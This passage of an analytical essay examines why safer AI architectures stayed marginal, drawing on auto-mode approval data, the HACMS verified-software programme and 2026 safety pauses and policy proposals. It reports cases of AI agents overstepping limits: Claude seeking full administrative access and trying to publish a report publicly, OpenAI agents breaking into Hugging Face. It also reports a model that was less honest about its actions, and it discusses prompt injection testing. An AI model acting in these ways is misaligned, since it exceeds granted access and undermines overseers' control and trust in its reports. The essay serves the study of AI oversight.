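Auto mode stopped 937 of the commands, or 89 per cent. Adding the testers' judgement to it would have stopped only six more. The testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

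Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it sells auto mode partly on the claim that teams using it produce about 25 per cent more pull requests. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and a developer might be more careful with a company's real database. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests tire people out and don't make them safe, but points out that auto mode still let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through. Still, the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too large for the testers' boredom to explain entirely.

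People pay more attention to plans than to individual actions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3 per cent of individual actions. This fits Drexler's argument that people should approve a strategy and leave the quick steps to machines. But a user may reject a plan because it uses the wrong database or costs too much, so the figure is better evidence that users pay attention to plans than that their review makes the product safer.

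Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are still supervising, but in a different way. That is plausible, though users most often interrupted to supply missing technical details or because Claude was slow or doing too much. Few of the reasons Anthropic lists seem to involve stopping a dangerous action.

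### Do the names mislead anyone?

A person who buys an assistant may expect software that only answers questions, and so may give it access to files and accounts. A regulator might make the same mistake and write rules for chatbots. Neither would learn much about a product's capabilities from its advertising. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT agent, it suggested asking the agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese breakfast. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was treating the model as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe harm.

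By 2025 many companies were advertising autonomy, which weakens this complaint. A company trying to conceal what its software does would be unlikely to name a feature Autopilot. OpenAI put "agent" in its product's name, and the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls the product "a new agentic model" and lists its browser, its terminal and the outside accounts it can use, so a regulator who read the document would know what kind of product it was. ITPro's *GitHub just unveiled a new AI coding agent for Copilot* (2025) reported that the new agent worked autonomously "rather than as an AI 'assistant'".

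Promises of control are more likely than product names to mislead. "You're always in control" is true in that users can stop ChatGPT agent whenever they like, but a reader could easily take it to mean that somebody will notice when something goes wrong. Anthropic's testers, using a different product that relied on the same kind of approval, noticed about one time in seven. Researchers could test the effect of names by showing people the same product under several names and asking what they think it will do without permission.

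"Assistant" can also be read more generously, as stating a real aim of deferring to the user. A human assistant may know more than the boss and work alone for days, but the boss still decides what the work is for. Similarly, an aircraft's copilot can fly the plane, but the captain is in command. On this reading, a METR horizon of 16 hours doesn't make the name false, because "assistant" doesn't imply limited ability.

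Developers do train these products to defer to users. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask before taking actions with real consequences, and Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 per cent of cases. Claude itself classified these reasons, and Anthropic admits that some of the questions may have been unnecessary.

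The training doesn't always work. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public website instead. Neither user had asked for what Claude tried to do. Anthropic says that auto mode, a check outside the model, blocked both attempts.

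An agent can also defer to the wrong person. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in a web page or file, and an agent that reads them may obey them as if they came from its user. Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 such attacks succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode of OpenAI's coding product. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of its checking system shortly before Anthropic published the results.

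Developers therefore have to train deference into a model and then protect it, and the training can go wrong in the ways that worried people who proposed safer designs. Karnofsky's tool depended much less on deference, since a person would have had to grant the administrative role or publish the report.

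## Why most proposals stayed marginal, and what adoption would have required

A lack of money or unfinished ideas can't explain every proposal that stayed marginal, and the other common explanations also have exceptions. Tool AI needed no research grant or new theory. Companies were already selling software of this kind, including GitHub's original Copilot, but many customers moved on to agents.

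### Lost capability and moving targets

Some safer designs lacked something users wanted. With a tool, the customer must do the last step of every job, and many would rather the AI did it. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that competition would turn AI systems into agents even if developers knew how to keep them as "mere tools". He expects people to "take the human out of the loop once the human is not contributing".

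Lost capability explains less about why Drexler's open agency was only partly adopted. Anthropic's team of subagents outperformed a single agent, and Anthropic accepted a large increase in computing for that gain. Drexler also wanted independently trained critics and a person to choose the plan. Waiting for a person slows the product down, but extra critics would mainly add cost. Lost capability therefore explains the absence of a person choosing the plan better than it explains the absence of critics.

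General models also overtook some projects before they were ready. ARIA cancelled its machine learning award for this reason, and Conjecture's customers had less need for hand-built reliability as ordinary models improved. But better general models can remove a proposal's performance advantage without affecting its safety argument, so this explanation doesn't fit Scientist AI. Its main selling point is the absence of hidden goals, which better general models haven't provided. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

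### Demand, money and unfinished ideas

Bengio blames incentives, chiefly the quick profits that laboratories expect from agents, and Leahy blames the lack of anything to stop reckless developers. The medicine supply project fits their account, since companies have joined in the modelling but ARIA, a public agency, funds the work. LawZero fits less well, because Canada and Germany promised it money before anyone had built a complete Scientist AI. Both governments also wanted jobs and technology of their own, but some demand for a safer design clearly existed by 2026.

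Conjecture couldn't afford to train its "empty language model", but cost was hardly an obstacle to building an open agency. A small team could assemble one from models that several companies already sell, using one model for planning and others for criticism, and try it on ordinary software repairs. Nobody is known to have published such a test comparing an open agency with a mainstream agent.

Critics such as Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds argue that some designs stayed marginal because they couldn't do what their proposers wanted. They have a good case against proofs about biology, where nobody can write the necessary world model. LawZero also lacks an algorithm for separating facts from opinions, though that may only need more work. But this explanation doesn't fit tool AI or the verified software in DARPA's vehicles, which worked from the start and still didn't become the normal way to build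 AI systems or software.

Bengio and Dickson could both be right, since they are mostly talking about different things. There is no accurate model of a human body, which a shortage of buyers can't explain. Few companies pay for verified software, and the difficulty of modelling a body isn't the reason.

### Replacing a system and adding to one

Frontier developers adopted human feedback, which they could add to a model they already had. LawZero seems to have drawn the same lesson, since it decided to start with a guardrail for existing models. But developers also abandoned additions that were no longer worthwhile, such as rewards for individual reasoning steps. And OpenAI changed the architecture itself for a commercial reason when it added looped layers to GPT-6 Astra. That change was much smaller than replacing the whole system, but it shows that a developer will redesign part of its main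 product for a large enough gain.

Some proposers would object to judging their designs by whether they replaced mainstream AI. Bengio offered the guardrail as a separate use of his design from the beginning, and davidad hoped that a demonstration would change what governments thought possible. Ammann lists "discursive impact" among the aims of ARIA's revised programme, meaning that working systems with quantitative guarantees would show engineers and regulators what can be done, and so change what others attempt.

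This defence is fair because davidad stated the aim in his original plan rather than inventing it after a disappointment. But the defence still depends on the programme having results to show. ARIA has no certified system in operation, so any influence so far must have come mostly from the papers and the programme itself.

### What the record cannot separate

Until September 2026, LawZero had neither a finished algorithm nor enough money for a large training run. More money might have produced the algorithm earlier, but funders may also have held back because there wasn't one, and the history is consistent with both explanations.

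The Canadian and German funding may help show which explanation is right. If LawZero trains a system from scratch and it predicts badly, the critics' case against the idea will look stronger. If it predicts well at a reasonable cost and no developer uses it, Bengio's account of incentives will look stronger. A mediocre result would settle little, because the funding may cover only one attempt.

Lost capability and missing demand are also hard to tell apart as reasons for low adoption. A customer might turn down a bounded system because it does too little or because somebody else would pay for the accidents it prevents, and the sale is lost either way. Separating the two would require a case where only one factor changed, such as an insurer starting to offer a discount for bounded systems while the systems themselves stayed the same.

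Human feedback is a similarly poor guide to what adoption requires, because any of several differences might explain its adoption. It was cheap, it could be added to an existing model, and customers liked the result. Most of the researchers who developed it also worked at OpenAI or DeepMind, whereas Conjecture, ARIA and LawZero had to persuade other organisations. Working inside a frontier developer is evidently not enough, since OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 appeal to preserve readable reasoning and the company still released a model that was harder to monitor.

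### Verified software in flight

DARPA's HACMS programme, a precedent outside AI, narrows the possibilities because it had public money, methods that worked and a way into existing machines. It aimed to protect vehicles from hackers by proving properties of their software. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the programme began by giving professional attackers six weeks with several vehicles and all their source code. The attackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could take control of a small commercial quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer.

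Over the next 16 months, researchers replaced much of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the new code was free of the memory errors attackers often exploit, and that it would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. They also proved that every valid message reaching the quadcopter would eventually get to the motor controller. The attackers returned for another six weeks and failed to break in. The proofs assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and the attackers were not allowed to touch the machine. A radio jammer could still have cut the quadcopter off from its operator.

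In the next phase, the researchers deliberately included some unverified software. One computer on the quadcopter now controlled the flight, and a second handled missions and communication with the ground. On the second, the seL4 kernel separated a compartment running a camera program on Linux, an ordinary operating system, from one running the verified security-critical code. This time the attackers started with full control of the Linux compartment. They destroyed the camera program in mid-flight, but couldn't get out of the compartment or disturb the flight. Boeing used the same arrangement in a helicopter that can carry two people, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

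DARPA then studied where else the methods could be used, including ground robots, military transport vehicles, ships' control systems and satellites. Every study produced a report, and some also produced a working demonstration on part of a system. In 2017, Fisher and colleagues still hoped that military buyers would start to require proofs. Contractors would then have to learn the methods and could reuse them in products such as pacemakers. Of the eight verified systems they listed, industry was adopting seL4 and could buy the CompCert compiler, while the other six were research prototypes. Nine years later, Ammann credits HACMS with showing that the approach was possible in principle, but says the effort of proof has scaled badly with system size.

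Verification took considerable effort. The proof of the seL4 kernel is nearly 50 times as long as the kernel. Fisher and colleagues count two person-years for designing and writing the kernel, 11 for proving it correct, and nine more for better proof tools. Their count is lower than the one in ARIA's cybersecurity call. Verification also delayed products and left them with fewer features. Speed was a smaller problem, since on one standard measure passing a message took seL4 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for an unverified kernel.

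Weaker methods spread more easily. Facebook built a checker called INFER, which looks for only a few kinds of fault but examines a proposed change in under ten minutes. Developers have to deal with whatever it finds before they can add the change to the main program. At Amazon, an engineer who wanted colleagues to try a method for exhaustively checking designs called it "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" rather than "formal methods", and more of them adopted it.

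HACMS suggests that a working demonstration is not enough to secure adoption. The helicopter flew normally and withstood the attacks, so lost capability and unworkable ideas explain little of why adoption stayed limited. The cost of proof and the shortage of buyers who had to pay it explain more. We can't tell from HACMS which of the two mattered more, because a buyer with a strong enough reason would have accepted the cost.

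### What adoption would have required

The cases suggest four conditions. Few proposals would need all of them.

To be adopted, an alternative design has to demonstrate that it can perform about as well as a frontier model on at least one real job, with the same amount of human work, while giving some measurable protection that the frontier model lacks. HACMS did this with an aircraft that felt no different to the pilot but was harder to attack. The open agency is probably the easiest proposal to test this way, because nobody would have to train a new model.

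Adoption would have required uses valuable enough to justify the expense of a guarantee. Ammann thinks that guaranteed systems for uses such as balancing power grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials could bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Much of that would go to patients, electricity customers and everyone else who avoids an accident, rather than to the seller. A guarantee also has to be useful to people who didn't produce it. For example, a hospital gains less from a certified ordering system if its regulator can't verify that the proof applies to the installed system.

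Adoption would have needed someone to make owners pay for failures or to mandate a guarantee outright. Fisher and colleagues expected complete proofs to remain too expensive in some industries unless regulation, liability or insurance required them. They noted that society has traditionally not held software developers responsible for faults in their software.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let c be the cost of verification, r the amount by which it reduces the probability of an accident, D the damage from the accident and λ the share of the damage that the maker has to pay. Verification pays for itself when

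λ × r × D > c.

Suppose the maker of an insulin pump can verify its software for £3 million, roughly what ARIA expects one of its teams to cost. Verification lowers the chance of a £200 million disaster over the life of the product from 6 to 1 per cent, which saves society an expected £10 million. If the maker would have to pay for all the damage, verification is well worth the money. If it would pay for only a fifth, it would save an expected £2 million, less than verification costs, so it will leave the software unverified. The maker gains from verification only if λ, the share of the damage it would pay for, is above 0.3.

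Liability works less well for the largest dangers, because a company can't pay out more than it has. If a company with $1 trillion available caused $10 trillion of damage, λ could be no higher than 0.1, whatever the law required. Mowshowitz similarly distinguishes damage that OpenAI could easily pay for from damage with no limit. For unlimited damage, a government would have to require the safer design in advance. Insurers would struggle to set a price, because nobody yet knows how often a certified AI system fails because of something its model left out. ARIA's planned attacks on verified software could provide a first estimate.

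Developers are more willing to add a guardrail or a proof checker than to start again, but an addition may leave the dangerous part unchanged. The HACMS researchers got around this by adding seL4 beneath existing software, so that the software could act only within limits that seL4 enforced. Similarly, a guardrail or gatekeeper would change the architecture if a frontier model could affect the world only through it.

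Confinement is harder to adopt for AI. The quadcopter could fly without its camera program, so nobody minded much how tightly seL4 confined that program. But customers are paying for the frontier model itself, and every limit on it may remove something they want.

Human feedback was adopted even though it met only the conditions about demonstrations and existing models, because it improved the product. A design that gives users less capability also needs someone to value the protection or require it.

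### Whether 2026 created the demand

Frontier developers became more willing to accept delays and extra computing for safety after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also expanded its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

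Leike had guessed that even a 10 per cent loss of performance might be too much to accept. His figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI was mostly monitoring its own training and testing, where it had no customers to lose. Still, the company accepted substantial overhead for safety once it had seen what its agents could do.

On 20 September, a configuration fault gave an agent in training limited access to the internet. OpenAI then halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument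 that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing its releases.

In principle, a demand for safety cases could favour a different architecture, because a developer that had to meet aviation's standards might well prefer a system whose safety was easier to argue for. A certificate from a guaranteed safe system would be an unusually strict safety case. LawZero has published a formal safety case for Scientist AI, though it rests on assumptions nobody has tested in a trained system. OpenAI admits that aviation's level of rigour is hard to achieve for AI models, because unexpected complexity appears at each new level of capability. Conjecture made a similar complaint in 2023 and concluded that developers should build something else. OpenAI instead calls safety cases an "aspirational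 north star" and is improving the safeguards around its existing models.

OpenAI's guidelines are written for an ordinary frontier model. They recommend removing training tasks that reward cheating, hiding the chain of thought from automated graders, strengthening the sandbox and monitoring the agents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment. OpenAI also recommends storing the agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. This helps investigate incidents and has little obvious commercial value, so the safety motive seems real even though the architecture hasn't changed.

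OpenAI and Anthropic also paused to spend time and money on safety, but both planned to continue along the mainstream path afterward. According to Mowshowitz's account, OpenAI hopes to put the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra through more reinforcement learning and build later models from it. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

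So far, the law has required even less change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how it applies relevant parts of its existing safety framework to meet new requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a European code of practice. A law requiring outside audits would make such documents more trustworthy. But an auditor who checks whether a company follows its own safety plan has no reason to ask for a different kind of model, unless the law sets a standard that the present kind can't meet.

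Amodei wants Congress to go further, and in an essay of 30 November 2026 he called for risk assessments before training, evaluators working inside the companies, and mandatory testing by public agencies or licensed outsiders. Under his proposal, authorities could block a model they considered too dangerous, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, whereas Anthropic is starting with a 14-day wait.

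Two parts of Amodei's plan might indirectly help an alternative architecture. A developer whose model could be blocked would have a reason to choose a design whose safety was easier to demonstrate. Companies would also remain liable for harm even if they followed all the new rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). They would therefore still have a financial interest in safety after passing the required tests. However, Amodei believes people can build AI safely on the present path if they slow down enough, and he didn't propose that developers change the design.

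None of this is law yet, and legislation has largely stalled in the United States, though that may change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Such a ban would supply the decision not to go straight to superintelligence, which Conjecture's roadmap took for granted. Bounded systems would still have to compete with ordinary agents below the limit, but no longer with the most powerful systems that companies could build.

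OpenAI's proposal of 30 November comes closest to a rule that could favour one architecture over another. It takes up Pachocki's call for common limits, and the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the company as saying the standards would have to "accommodate different technical approaches". If the rule set a high enough bar for monitoring, a company with a readable system could go ahead while a competitor with an opaque one had to wait, which would make readability commercially valuable.

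The choice of measure could undo this advantage. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Scientist AI is meant to predict very well without acting, so a limit based mainly on prediction could restrict it as much as an equally capable agent, even though the limit is motivated by fear of losing control. The rules would need to give developers credit for building a system that doesn't act.

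Adoption of alternative designs will depend heavily on who writes the safety standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. All three sell mainstream models and know most about the safeguards that suit those models. If the standards require those safeguards, a newcomer with a different design will have to install monitors for problems its system may not have. If the standards instead specify how much risk is acceptable and what evidence a developer must provide, the newcomer could try to meet them in its own way.
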